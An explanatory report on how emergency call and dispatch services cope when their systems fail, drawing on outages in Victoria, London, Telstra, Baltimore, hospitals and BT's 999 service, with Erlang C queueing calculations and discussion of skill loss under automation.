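Triple Zero Victoria takes emergency calls and dispatches police, fire and ambulance crews across the Australian state of Victoria. At about 5.30 p.m. on Wednesday 20 November 2024, its CAD system crashed and stopped automatically choosing the nearest available crews. Staff took details with pen and paper and assigned crews themselves until the system returned at 7.15 p.m. (Godde, *Pen and paper deployed as emergency system crashes*). The minister for emergency services, Jaclyn Symes, said that the outage on 20 November lasted two hours, a rounder figure, and that about 700 calls had come in (Parliament of Victoria, *Triple Zero Victoria*, 2024).

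The ambulance union's leader, Danny Hill, compared the work to speed chess on a board half the size of Melbourne. The telephones still worked, so the difficulty was in matching crews to patients. Hill said staff were getting better at handling crashes because they were so frequent, but Symes told parliament that the system had experienced no issues in the previous 18 months. Both could be right if Hill was thinking of a longer period or of smaller faults. The premier said officials were still investigating the effects.

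Seven hundred calls in two hours is 350 an hour, close to the service's average of 8,500 a day, or about 354 an hour (Triple Zero Victoria, *Annual Report 2024–25*, 2026). The staff therefore faced an ordinary load, at an awkward time of day, for less than two hours. They had a longer outage on 15 October 2025, when a 90-minute power failure at one centre disabled the software from about 12.30 a.m. until 4 a.m. (Davis, *Power outage takes out Victoria's Triple Zero dispatch software*, 2025). Engineers needed the extra time to restore the system so that it would keep running.

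### Why slower calls make long queues

Handling time is the time a staff member spends on one call, including the work after it. It is longer on paper because staff write by hand, spell out addresses that a screen would have shown, and wait for runners. London Ambulance Service calls its paper method "significantly slower", but neither it nor the procedures above give a figure. The example below assumes that paper doubles the handling time from four minutes to eight.

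The **offered load** is the amount of work arriving, measured in erlangs. It equals the number of calls an hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. Sixty calls an hour at four minutes each make 60 × 4/60 = 4 erlangs, enough to keep four people constantly busy, so six staff can manage with some slack. If each call takes eight minutes, the load is 8 erlangs. The same six people can then clear only 6 × 60/8 = 45 calls an hour, and the queue grows by about 15 callers an hour.

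Having more staff than erlangs does not remove waiting, because calls arrive unevenly. The Erlang C formula, which *Comparing Erlang A and Erlang C* describes as the most common queueing model for inbound call centres, estimates how much waiting remains. For *N* staff and an offered load of *A* erlangs, the share of callers who have to wait is

*C* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

where *X* = (*Aᴺ* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*), and *S* is the sum of *Aᵏ* / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. The exclamation mark means that the number is multiplied by every whole number below it. The mean wait over all callers is then

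*W* = *C* × *H* / (*N* − *A*)

where *H* is the handling time. With six staff and 4 erlangs, *S* is 42.87 and *X* is 17.07, so *C* is 17.07/59.93, or 28%. The mean wait is 0.285 × 4/2 = 0.57 minutes, about 34 seconds. The formula applies only when *N* is larger than *A*. Otherwise the queue never settles.

| Staff | Minutes per call | Offered load (erlangs) | Callers who wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
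| 6 | 4 | 4 | 28% | 34 seconds |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 59% | 3 minutes |
| 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 78% | 8.6 minutes |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | Nearly all | Grows without limit |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 65% | 5.2 minutes |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 41% | 98 seconds |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 24% | 39 seconds |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 14% | 17 seconds |

All the rows assume 60 calls an hour. Waiting rises much faster than handling time. Lengthening calls from four minutes to five makes the average wait about five times longer. When staff can barely keep up with calls, each additional person also shortens the wait considerably. The tenth member of staff cuts it by more than three minutes, and the eleventh by a further minute.

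These averages include callers who get an answer at once. With ten staff, 41% of callers have to wait, and they wait four minutes on average, which is long enough to matter for someone whose heart has stopped.

Callers would also face delays after the outage ended. After two hours on paper, six staff would have about 30 callers waiting, and a new caller at the back of the queue would wait around 40 minutes. Once the software returned, the six could handle 90 calls an hour while 60 came in, so the queue would take an hour to clear. If one of them typed in the cards from the outage instead of taking calls, it would take two hours.

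The example is close to Seattle's 911 centre, where Martinez Jordan and Stiber (2024), in *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems*, analysed a month of calls. The centre received an average of 57.25 calls an hour, each lasting about 204 seconds, and the Erlang C formula suggested six call takers if callers would tolerate waits of about ten seconds. If working on paper doubled the length of calls, the load would be 6.5 erlangs, and six call takers would fall behind. Even with the normal system, they would struggle in the busiest hour of that month, when 137 calls produced a load of 7.8 erlangs. In Victoria, 350 calls an hour would produce a load of 23 erlangs at four minutes each and 47 at eight.

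### London's paper system under heavy and normal load

London's ambulance service used the same paper method on New Year's Day 2017 and again that April, with very different results. Soon after midnight on New Year's Day, the dispatch software became too slow to use, and staff began working on paper at about half past midnight. The service normally takes 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m. but regularly gets more than 2,500 on that date, according to London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017). Staff could not keep up, even though they had regular training and used a card index with the same triage rules as the software.

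The service asked neighbouring ambulance services for help, but they were busy too. It then had calls redirected automatically, and other agencies answered 494 of them. Some calls went as far as Scotland, and one rang for nearly 25 minutes before anyone answered, according to BBC News' *IT fault led to new year London ambulance delays, report finds*. The software was available again within 90 minutes, but the service needed another four hours to return to normal because staff had to enter the paper records while calls kept coming.

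On 26 April 2017 the service deliberately went back to paper overnight to install software fixes. The upgrade failed and staff stayed on paper until 1.30 p.m., this time with no measurable delays, diverted calls or reports of a safety problem. A typical day brings 5,000 calls, about 750 of them before 6 a.m., which leaves about 236 an hour for the other 18 hours. New Year's morning brought over 415 an hour. If that April morning was typical, London's paper system handled at least a normal daytime load and failed at a little under twice that. The comparison is imperfect because managers can prepare for planned work and the number of staff on duty may have differed, but it makes poor training an unlikely explanation for the New Year's failure.

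Queues can cause harm without any computer fault. In late 2021, Victoria's emergency call service received more calls than its staff could handle. The state's Inspector-General for Emergency Management found that calls that should be answered in five seconds sometimes waited more than ten minutes. Godde reported that 33 people died during the pandemic as answering times lengthened.

### Where the formula goes wrong

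Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently at a constant average rate and that callers wait as long as necessary. *Modeling Bursts in the Arrival Process to an Emergency Call Center* (L'Ecuyer, Gustavsson and Olsson, 2018) describes the formula's assumptions as unrealistic for emergency centres and recommends simulation. The formula also gives long-run averages. With nine staff in the example, the average wait would take several hours to reach 5.2 minutes, so waits in a two-hour outage that began with few people waiting would probably be shorter than the table shows.

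**Hanging up** shortens the queue for everyone else, but the person who gives up may be the one who most needs help. Martinez Jordan and Stiber cite an earlier result for a busy call centre in which 3.1% of callers gave up, which cut the average wait from 8.8 seconds to 3.7. In their own simulation of Seattle, raising the rate from 45.6 to 84.2 calls an hour increased the mean wait only from 6.8 seconds to 9.4, but the share of callers who hung up rose from 9% to 27.3%, so a supervisor watching only the average wait would be misled.

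**Redialling** brings many of those people back. The Seattle model assumes that 85% of callers who do not get through try again, a figure from the National Emergency Number Association, the US professional body for 911. The Erlang A model accounts for callers who hang up but assumes they never call back. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of telephone lines for US food benefits, found that this assumption leads to understaffing. Benefit callers differ from emergency callers, but both usually still need help after they hang up.

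Call counts can also lead managers to plan for too many or too few staff. Suppose 60 people an hour have an emergency, 27% of attempts fail, and callers redial after 85% of those failures. The centre would register about 78 attempts and answer 57. Planning for 78 calls would result in too many staff, and planning for 57 would result in too few. *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (2013) also notes that ignoring redials can cause overstaffing or understaffing, depending on how the forecast is made.

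Bursts of calls are the hardest to handle for a control room working on paper. L'Ecuyer and colleagues examined six months of Swedish emergency calls from 2016 and found 984 incidents, such as fires and road accidents, that each generated at least five calls. The average was 6.7 calls over about ten minutes. Of these bursts, 155 had 15 calls or more, with an average of about 24, and a single event sometimes prompted over 40 calls in less than two minutes.

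In the example, eleven staff working on paper have three people's worth of spare capacity. A burst of 24 eight-minute calls adds 192 minutes of work, which they would need about an hour to absorb. Repeat reports of the same crash can be much shorter if the call taker knows that someone has already reported it. When staff work on paper, the call taker finds that out from someone shouting across the room or by looking at the dispatcher's board.

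### Keeping the queue short

**Extra staff on call.** Increasing the number of call takers from six to eleven nearly restores the normal wait in the example, but other jobs need staff too. South East Coast's procedure requires each room to have a gate keeper, at least two runners, two people to pass calls between the rooms, one person for calls from outside the area and a loggist. These are at least seven posts per room that don't involve answering emergency calls from the public, though some people could perhaps combine roles.

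The main risk is that extra staff arrive late. If five additional call takers reach the room 45 minutes into an outage, about 11 callers are already waiting. The enlarged team can answer 82 calls an hour and would need another half hour to clear the queue. In Victoria's 105-minute outage, someone who lived an hour away would have helped for only 45 minutes. Staff already in the building are more useful, which is why South East Coast first stops training and office work.

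Triple Zero Victoria says its support staff also have the skills to help at busy times, and the agency formed a surge pool of call takers after the 2021 crisis, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Building A Strong And Resilient Triple Zero System*. When an earlier fault forced New York to dispatch ambulances by hand for nearly two hours, the fire department said it had extra staff ready for the change, according to CBS New York's *NYC's Computerized 911 Dispatch System Goes Down; Operators Manually Process Calls*.

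Employee totals can overstate this reserve. Symes told parliament that around 1,275 people at the Victorian agency were able to answer calls. That was the agency's whole workforce in June 2024, of whom 896 were frontline call takers or dispatchers. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half people working 38 hours each, before leave or sickness. The 896 could therefore fill about 200 seats at any moment, and dispatchers need many of those seats.

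Centres can also share calls. *Connect dispatch centers for call handling improves performance* (Penverne, Terré et al., 2019) tested a French arrangement that gives each call to the first free person in any of several centres, and found that it helps most during overload. By the Erlang formula, two separate rooms, each with ten staff and 60 eight-minute calls an hour, have a mean wait of 98 seconds. If the 20 staff share all the calls, the wait falls to about 31 seconds. However, the partner rooms may be busy for the same reason, as London found on New Year's Day. A partner still on its normal system must also pass the details of each call back to a room that can only write them down.

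**Shorter scripts** reduce handling time. If call takers could cut a paper call from eight minutes to six, eight staff would give a mean wait of about 64 seconds, a shorter wait than with ten staff and eight-minute calls. Services can postpone questions that do not affect the response, such as those asked for statistics.

Cutting triage questions risks under-triage. A question near the end of the script may reveal that a stroke caused a fall, and a call taker who skips it ranks the patient too low without knowing. Hurried address checks can send a crew to the wrong street, which loses far more time than the hurry saved. South East Coast keeps the full script for most callers. For Category 1, it sends the card early while the questions continue, which gets the ambulance moving sooner but doesn't free the call taker any earlier.

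**Load shedding** means deliberately dropping or delaying less urgent work so that urgent work still gets done. London sent some low-risk callers to the 111 line. South East Coast tells callers who need only a family doctor during working hours to contact the practice themselves, and it tells people already talking to its 111 staff to ring back to reach a different provider. Oakland, California, handled only top-priority calls during its outage. Air traffic services can delay flights on the ground when staff have to enter flight plans by hand, as British staff did in August 2023.

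Shedding saves less time than it seems to, because someone must usually talk to callers to find out which of them can wait. Suppose call takers spend two minutes on each caller they turn away and eight on everyone else. If they turn away a quarter of the 60 callers, the load falls from 8 erlangs to 6.5, which is still too much for six people. They would have to turn away more than a third to stop the queue growing. Turning away half would cut the load to 5 erlangs, with an average wait of about three minutes. A recorded message asking people with minor problems to hang up takes no staff time, but it leaves frightened or confused callers to triage themselves.

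A patient's condition may worsen during a delay. On New Year's Day 2017, a London call taker recorded a patient as conscious and breathing, which placed the call in the second-highest category. No ambulance could leave immediately because too many urgent calls were waiting. The call taker stayed on the line, learned that the patient had suddenly deteriorated, and raised the priority. An ambulance arrived 12 minutes later, but the patient had died. The service's review concluded that the volume of calls and the manual dispatch had potentially delayed treatment, and left it to the coroner to decide whether this affected the outcome.

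Staying on the line is the surest way to notice such a change, but a call taker who spends twenty minutes with one patient could have handled two and a half paper calls in that time. South East Coast instead suggests that a senior clinician review every patient awaiting an ambulance about every 30 minutes. The clinician can move a patient up the list or arrange a call from a colleague. If 30 patients were waiting and each needed a two-minute call every half hour, the calls alone would occupy two people full time.

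## Why do staff-run backups fail?

London's paper system broke down on New Year's Day 2017 because calls came in at nearly twice the normal daytime rate. Staff-run backups also fail on quiet nights, when experienced staff have time to work. Telstra's failed before dawn on a Friday, largely because a list of telephone numbers was out of date.

### Telstra's wrong numbers, 1 March 2024

At about 3:30 a.m., the operators who answer Australia's Triple Zero calls noticed that callers' details had stopped appearing on their screens. ACMA's *Investigation Report* (2024) traced the problem to a large number of medical alert devices that had restarted and were reconnecting to Telstra's mobile network. None was making a call, but each connection generated a location record. The surge exceeded the number of sessions that the main and secondary databases could handle, and an undiscovered software defect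 kept both from recovering.

The two databases supplied each caller's name, address and mobile location. They also held the main list of police, fire and ambulance numbers that operators use to transfer calls. One fault therefore removed both the caller's details and the list, leaving only the caller's number on the screen.

Under Telstra's backup procedure, operators asked callers where the emergency was, then looked up the right service on a second list in a separate database. Eight of the 24 numbers on that list were wrong. When a transfer failed, the operator wrote down the caller's number, the location and the service needed, and gave them to a supervisor. The supervisor phoned or emailed the service, which then had to ring the caller back.

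| What happened to the call | Calls | Breaches found |
|---|---|---|
| Operator transferred it by hand, without name or location data | 346 | 346 |
| Supervisor passed on the details for a call-back | 127 | 127 |
| Caller said they did not need help | 21 | 0 |
| Total | 494 | 473 |

A third of the numbers on the list were wrong, which affected 27% of the callers who needed help. Relaying those calls was also heavy work for a few people. There were 127 calls in 90 minutes, or about 85 an hour. If each took a supervisor three minutes (an assumed figure), the relay alone would have kept more than four supervisors constantly busy.

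Email made the delay worse. During the incident, staff received a new email address for Triple Zero Victoria, entered it wrongly and took 13 minutes to correct it. At the average rate, about 18 calls would have needed relaying in that time, though not all from Victoria. In *Our Triple Zero outage*, Telstra's chief executive, Brady (2024), called email a last resort that was "far from ideal". ACMA's account suggests that this last resort was planned, since Telstra had agreed with each service beforehand whether to relay calls by phone or email.

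One caller was seeking help for a man in cardiac arrest, who died. Critical Comms' *Telstra and Optus investigated by ACMA for public safety failures* reported that operators could not transfer the call. Danny Hill of the ambulance union said the caller was rung back only after the man had died (InDaily Queensland, *Triple Zero emergency number out of service for an hour*, 2024). On the day, Brady said Telstra did not yet understand how long the delay was or what effect it had (The New Daily, 2024). In her account that November, she apologised to the man's family without saying whether the delay contributed to his death, and ACMA made no finding on the point. The evidence for a late call-back is the union's account, and nobody has shown that a prompt transfer would have saved him.

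Hill also claimed that crews set out without knowing the details of the emergency and that some calls went to the wrong control room, particularly near state borders. Triple Zero Victoria said Telstra had passed on callers' details throughout and it had treated them as urgent.

ACMA's count of 473 breaches includes 346 calls that Telstra transferred successfully. The rules require the operator to transfer a call to the emergency service while the caller is still on the line, so calling back later does not comply. They also require Telstra to pass on the caller's name and the most precise location it has. Telstra could not access this information, but ACMA reasoned that Telstra still held it and so counted the successful transfers as breaches too. Telstra accepted that it had broken the rules but argued that breaches with a single cause should count as one.

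On ACMA's method, Telstra would have committed 473 breaches even if all 24 numbers had been right, because every transfer would still have lacked a location. The total is therefore a poor guide to how badly the backup list performed. ACMA's *Infringement Notice* penalised only 160 of the breaches, 80 of each kind, at A$18,780 each, or A$3,004,800 in all. Telstra paid, which under the notice's terms is not an admission of liability. In *Telstra pays $3 million penalty for Triple Zero outage*, ACMA's consumer lead, Samantha Yorke, blamed the breaches on Telstra's neglect of its backup phone data.

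Telstra corrected the eight numbers at once, scheduled regular reviews of the list and later changed how it handles updates from the emergency services. It also raised the database's connection limit, added monitoring, reproduced the fault in a laboratory and repaired the software defect. The companies that manage the alert devices changed them to register on the emergency channel only when making an emergency call. Most of this work makes the original fault less likely to recur. Only the changes to the list and to the call centre's continuity procedures would help if the databases failed again for some other reason.

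### Why backup lists go out of date

Staff-run backups can fail because of stale reference data, such as phone numbers, email addresses, maps and access codes that have changed since someone wrote them down. Operators use the main list all day, so they discover a wrong number the first time they dial it. Nobody dials the numbers on a backup list until the main one fails, so errors build up there unnoticed.

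Wrong numbers build up quickly in a contact list. If a tenth of the numbers change each year and nobody updates the list, about a third will be wrong after four years. With a list of 24 numbers, checking them all once a year would leave an average of 1.2 wrong at any moment, and checking monthly would leave 0.1. At two minutes a number, each monthly check would take one person 48 minutes.

Copying the main list to the backup every night would take even less work, as long as the copy is on equipment that does not fail with the original. South East Coast Ambulance Service's Fallback Guardian laptop does this for the service's case lists. A copied number can still be wrong, but operators use the main list every day and would probably have noticed the error.

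When an organisation changes a contact number, everyone else has to be told, and even a clear warning may not be enough. In September 2025, Optus sent its outage notices to an email address that a government department had replaced only seven days earlier, after warning companies weeks in advance, according to SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*. A senator asked why the old mailbox had no automatic reply, which would have been a cheap safeguard. Forwarding old telephone numbers to new ones for a year or so would be another.

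Telstra had an up-to-date address, but someone mistyped it while copying it under pressure, and the system didn't check that the message could arrive. A supervisor can guard against this by calling the recipient to ask whether the first email has come through.

### Requests that never arrived: Baltimore, 24 June 2025

In Baltimore, police who need an ambulance ask their own dispatcher, whose request normally reaches the fire department's dispatchers through the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system. Belson explains in *CAD outage, confusion highlighted in Baltimore in-custody death* that when CAD is down, someone usually has to relay the request another way, such as by telephone. On the night of 24 June 2025, CAD failed and ambulance requests for one man never reached the fire department's dispatchers.

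According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Report Concerning the Police-Involved Death in Baltimore City on June 24, 2025* (2026), Dontae Melton Jr., 31, walked up to a police car at 9:40 p.m., said someone was chasing him, and accepted the offer of an ambulance. He appeared to be in a mental health crisis and kept running into traffic, so officers handcuffed him and put restraints on his legs. They asked for medics at 9:48.

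At 9:55 the officers asked again. The dispatcher confirmed that the first request had been sent at 9:48 and another had just followed, but had no estimate of when anyone would arrive. By 10:12 Melton was unresponsive, and the officers told the dispatcher. They called twice more, at 10:19 and 10:22, but the fire department had received none of the requests. At about 10:27 they drove him to hospital themselves, and he died several hours later.

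The officers had asked for medics five times through the same dispatcher, but repeating the request could not help while the link beyond the dispatcher was broken. One officer suggested bypassing the link by going to the nearest fire station to ask in person, but the sergeant refused. The hospital was less than five minutes away, according to CBS News' *A mom says failures in Baltimore's 911 system led to her son's death*, but the sergeant had thought it unsafe to move a man who could not hold himself upright in a police car. For most of the wait, the officers also had reason to believe that medics were coming.

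Confusion between teams is hard to notice because each team's information makes sense on its own. The police dispatcher believed the requests had been sent, while the fire dispatchers had received none, just as if there were no patient. In normal operation the software showed both teams the same record, so a staff-run backup has to keep their information consistent as well as pass on requests.

Aircraft crews and controllers confirm messages by read-back: the receiver repeats what was said. In a control room, the fire dispatcher would repeat the address and name the unit assigned. A police dispatcher who had no unit number to give the officers would then know that nobody had accepted the request. The missing arrival time at 9:55 was a similar clue, and it came 32 minutes before the police car left for the hospital.

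The system also kept going down and restarting. Belson, who reviewed recorded radio traffic for the *Baltimore Sun*, describes someone on the police side announcing that CAD was going down again for eight to ten minutes. On the fire side, one worker warned another that the system had restarted but that its list was unreliable because calls had been stuck in it. Staff who switch between screen and telephone can easily assume that the other method has carried a message. South East Coast avoids some of this confusion by letting only named managers end paper working.

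Much about the night remains unknown. About 30 minutes of radio traffic are missing from the public archive that Belson used. The Attorney General's office declined to charge any officer, but it could legally investigate only the police, so it did not examine the dispatchers' actions. The mayor said backup procedures existed and investigators would look at how staff had used them, according to CBS News. At an April 2026 hearing, the council president ruled out, for legal reasons, any discussion of past outages, according to The Daily Record's *Baltimore to replace aging emergency dispatch system after in-custody death* (2026).

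It is also unclear whether medics would have saved Melton. The medical examiner attributed his death to a combination of drug intoxication, overheating and restraint, and classed it as a homicide, a category for deaths caused by another person's deliberate act, whether or not the act was a crime. His family sued the city in December 2026, alleging that a botched response contributed to his death (Thompson, 2026, *Family of Dontae Melton Jr. sues Baltimore over his death*).

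Baltimore's CAD system handles about 2.1 million calls a year on software more than 20 years old. By the council president's count, it failed 12 times in 2024 and 2025, but it had not failed in 2026 by the time of the hearing. The city has obtained US$11.7 million from the state and federal governments for a replacement, though its chief information officer would not say definitively that this would be enough. The work may take several years. Until then, the telephone procedure between the police and fire dispatchers remains the city's protection if the system fails again.

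### Hospitals without their electronic records

Hospitals offer more systematic evidence because their staff file safety reports when something goes wrong. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2017) searched 80,381 of these reports and found 76 that explicitly described a safety event during downtime, when the electronic record was unavailable. According to Davis, in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*, the reports covered three years at a large health system in the mid-Atlantic United States and included planned downtime.

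In 35 of the 76 reports (46%), staff had not followed the downtime procedure or had none to follow. In 21 (28%), a safety event occurred even though staff had carried out the procedure successfully. The remaining 20 presumably lacked enough detail to tell. About half of the reports concerned the laboratory and 14.5% concerned medication.

These shares cover only cases in which something went wrong and somebody reported it. Because nobody files a report on an uneventful downtime, they cannot show how often staff ignore procedures in general, or how much safer a procedure makes a ward. The small number of reports does not show that downtime is safe, either. The 76 reports are about 0.095% of the database, and 0.095% of three years is 25 hours. If the records were down for less time than that, downtime produced more reports per hour than normal operation did, even without counting incidents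 that staff were too busy to report.

Patient identification was a common problem. An electronic record attaches a name, number and test order to each sample, but staff working on paper have to make that link themselves. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study based on the views of specialists in western Austria, points out that manual workarounds create more errors and remove the electronic checks that would have caught them.

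Working on paper can both cause more errors and weaken the checks that catch them, and the two effects multiply. Suppose staff using software make an error in 2% of entries and the checks catch 90% of those errors, so 0.2% of entries get through with an error. If working on paper doubles the error rate to 4% and the remaining checks catch only half, 2% get through, so ten times as many errors reach a patient. Ambulance control room staff face the same problem when they write addresses by hand, which is why South East Coast has a gate keeper check every card.

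Checks by people can lapse when they are most needed. At King's College Hospital in London, staff moved intensive care prescriptions to paper charts during an unplanned downtime. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, compared the paper charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists double-checked the charts, but not consistently, because of when the failure happened. This was one event in one hospital, so the error rate may not be typical.

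Staff-run backups can also cause delays. Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, compared paper records from downtimes at two hospitals with normal performance and found that laboratory results took 62% longer on average. They write in their introduction that most hospitals are not adequately prepared for downtime, but the study did not test this. Slower results do not necessarily lead to crowding. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* found a substantial rise in workload across three departments, but an inconsistent effect on patients' length of stay and on occupancy. Two of the departments kept their records on paper during the breakdown and the third used a spreadsheet, so some of the differences may come from how staff recorded the times.

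Lack of practice probably explains part of the 46%. *Understanding the scope of downtime threats*, a review by Larsen, Rao and Sasangohar, describes how unexpected downtime rapidly forces staff onto paper methods they rarely practise. Control room workers have the same difficulty because each of them rarely experiences a real outage. Technical staff do too. In June 2023, BT's engineers failed in their first attempt to switch to the 999 backup because they were unfamiliar with the procedure. Drills can provide this practice if managers find time for them.

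### Loss of skill under automation

Training in the backup procedure may not be enough if staff have also lost the judgement that the procedure assumes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer do the task well. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

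She added that operators need to know the current state of the process to make good decisions. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. A dispatcher whose screen goes black has no such time to prepare. If rebuilding a picture of the crews and waiting patients took half an hour, that would take up more than a quarter of Victoria's 105-minute outage in November 2024. Printed case lists shorten the job, but they do not show how the situation was developing.

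Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they gained by doing the work themselves, and that their successors will not have those skills. This applies strongly to control rooms whose software is 20 years old, because many of the staff have never dispatched without it. Drills have to teach them from the beginning. Bainbridge drew on experience and earlier research and ran no experiment, so her paper cannot show how fast skills decline or which ones go first.

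In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, graded their performance and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

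The sample was small and the study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it cannot prove that automation caused the weaknesses. Some pilots may also be prone to mind-wandering regardless of their equipment. If the pattern carries over to dispatchers, they could still fill in cards and use the radio but would struggle to keep track of crews without a live map. They might also be slow to suspect a screen that was running but showing wrong information. A drill in which staff only copy details onto cards would then be a poor test, because it exercises the skills that people retain.

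The most direct measurement of skill after routine use of AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

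Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes between the two periods could be responsible. The centres did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, 734 of them with AI. Doctors who were working faster or were more tired would find less. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than the rate without AI in the earlier period. If doctors had only become dependent on the AI, their detection rate with it should not have fallen below the old level, unless the AI added little. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, though it may be long enough to change where a doctor looks.

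How closely endoscopy resembles emergency work depends on the task. An endoscopist searches a moving picture for something easy to miss, much as a call taker listens for signs that a patient is not breathing properly. A call taker who relies on software to pick out those signs might listen less closely when the software stops. Scripted triage is different because call takers at South East Coast read the questions from Solo during an outage and never have to rank patients from memory. They have less skill to lose, as long as the script is still available. Senior clinicians are more exposed to skill loss because they have to spot overdose and suicide calls themselves when working on paper.

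## Why do software backups fail?

A software backup doesn't depend on runners or on staff staying in practice between emergencies, but it can still fail when staff need it. This happened to two British services about nine weeks apart in the summer of 2023. BT's engineers could not move 999 calls onto a backup that was ready to take them. At NATS, which provides most of the United Kingdom's air traffic control, the backup took over automatically within seconds and then stopped for the same reason as the main system.

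### The 999 outage of 25 June 2023

Between 6:24 and 7:31 on a Sunday morning, BT's agents lost callers while transferring them to the emergency services. The cause was a configuration error in a file on a BT server, according to *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024), an announcement by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The error made agents' computers restart as soon as a call arrived, logged agents out, and sent some callers back into the queue.

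BT's network managers heard of the problem at 6:40 and gathered specialists on a conference call at 7:20, according to BT Group's own review a few days later. The 999 service ran on three clusters of equipment, each able to handle every call. Only one was faulty, so the other two could have carried on, but no alarm had sounded and the engineers could not tell which one to take out. At 7:25 they decided to abandon all three and move every call to a separate backup.

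**Total loss, 7:31 to 8:50 a.m.** The first attempt to switch to the backup failed. Ofcom attributed this to human error, caused by poorly documented instructions and a team that did not know the process. BT and the UK government's review blamed the complexity of the process. Both explanations can be true, because people depend heavily on instructions when they carry out a complicated procedure for the first time.

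BT took until 7:46 to realise that the switch had failed. At the service's average of 67 calls a minute, about 1,000 calls would have come in during those 15 minutes, though there may be fewer calls early on a Sunday. A test call straight after the switch would have revealed the problem.

While trying to restore the service, the engineers brought one of the three clusters back into use and happened to choose the faulty one. BT said this was why nobody could connect. The backup began taking landline calls at 8:37 and mobile calls at 8:50. Control room staff had spent the first hour ringing back people whose calls had dropped. Then their phones stopped ringing, and BT did not email them an explanation until 8:01.

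**Slow service, 8:50 a.m. to 4:56 p.m.** Callers could now get through, but the backup supplied no automatic location data, so each call took longer. People who had failed to connect earlier were also ringing again. Ofcom found that the backup struggled with the load and that its capacity and functions were inadequate for demand BT could reasonably have expected. BT began moving emergency calls back to the main system at 2:52 p.m. and finished about two hours later.

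Nobody had prepared a national message for the public. The government issued its first statement at about 3:45 p.m., and until then advice varied by region. Some organisations told people to ring 101 for the police or 111 for health problems, but this advice does not apply in some parts of the country, such as Northern Ireland. The fire service and coastguard had no alternative number. The outage also disrupted the text relay service, leaving people with hearing and speech difficulties unable to telephone anyone.

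### Was BT right to switch?

The failed switch turned a partial loss of calls into a total one, but BT might also have lost many calls by staying on the main system. If the three clusters shared the traffic equally, about a third of calls were reaching the faulty one. BT did not start returning emergency calls to the main system until almost seven and a half hours after it decided to switch. Losing a third of calls for that long would equal losing every call for about two and a half hours, nearly twice as long as the total outage.

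Counting callers instead of calls reverses the result. If each new attempt had a one-in-three chance of reaching the faulty cluster, only one caller in 27 would have failed three times in a row. Over seven and a half hours, that equals about 17 minutes of total loss. Staying would then have been better, provided callers kept trying.

As a third option, the engineers could have taken one cluster out of service at a time and checked whether calls still dropped. With one faulty cluster among three, two trials would have been enough to identify it. But they did not know that only one was faulty, and calls would have kept failing during the trials.

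### Three counts of the people affected

| Source | Published | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT Group | June 2023 | Calls that failed (provisional) | 11,470 |
| UK government | March 2024 | Callers whom BT identified and rang back (provisional) | 9,641 |
| Ofcom | July 2024 | Callers with at least one failed attempt | 12,392 |
| Ofcom | July 2024 | Failed attempts | Nearly 14,000 |

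The first two figures probably come from the same list, because BT and the government both describe a round of return calls that ended at 8:16 a.m. on 28 June 2023. BT counted calls and the government counted people, some of whom had rung more than once. BT could not reach 253 of them. Its practice was to pass such cases to the police.

Ofcom counted 2,751 more callers than the government did, and it did not explain the gap when it announced the fine. Its year-long investigation may have found failures that BT's first search missed, in which case some callers may never have received a return call. Or Ofcom may have included people who failed once and then got through, who would not have needed a return call. Ofcom's figure is the better one to quote for the size of the outage because it is the latest and is not provisional. When each report came out, the emergency services had confirmed no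 cases of serious harm.

### The fine and the repairs

Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million for poor preparation, not for the software fault itself. The fine was reduced from £25 million because BT admitted liability and settled. British law requires telecoms companies to prepare for anything that compromises the availability of their networks. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023), BT lacked clearly defined and tested procedures for such an event and a backup capable of limiting the harm.

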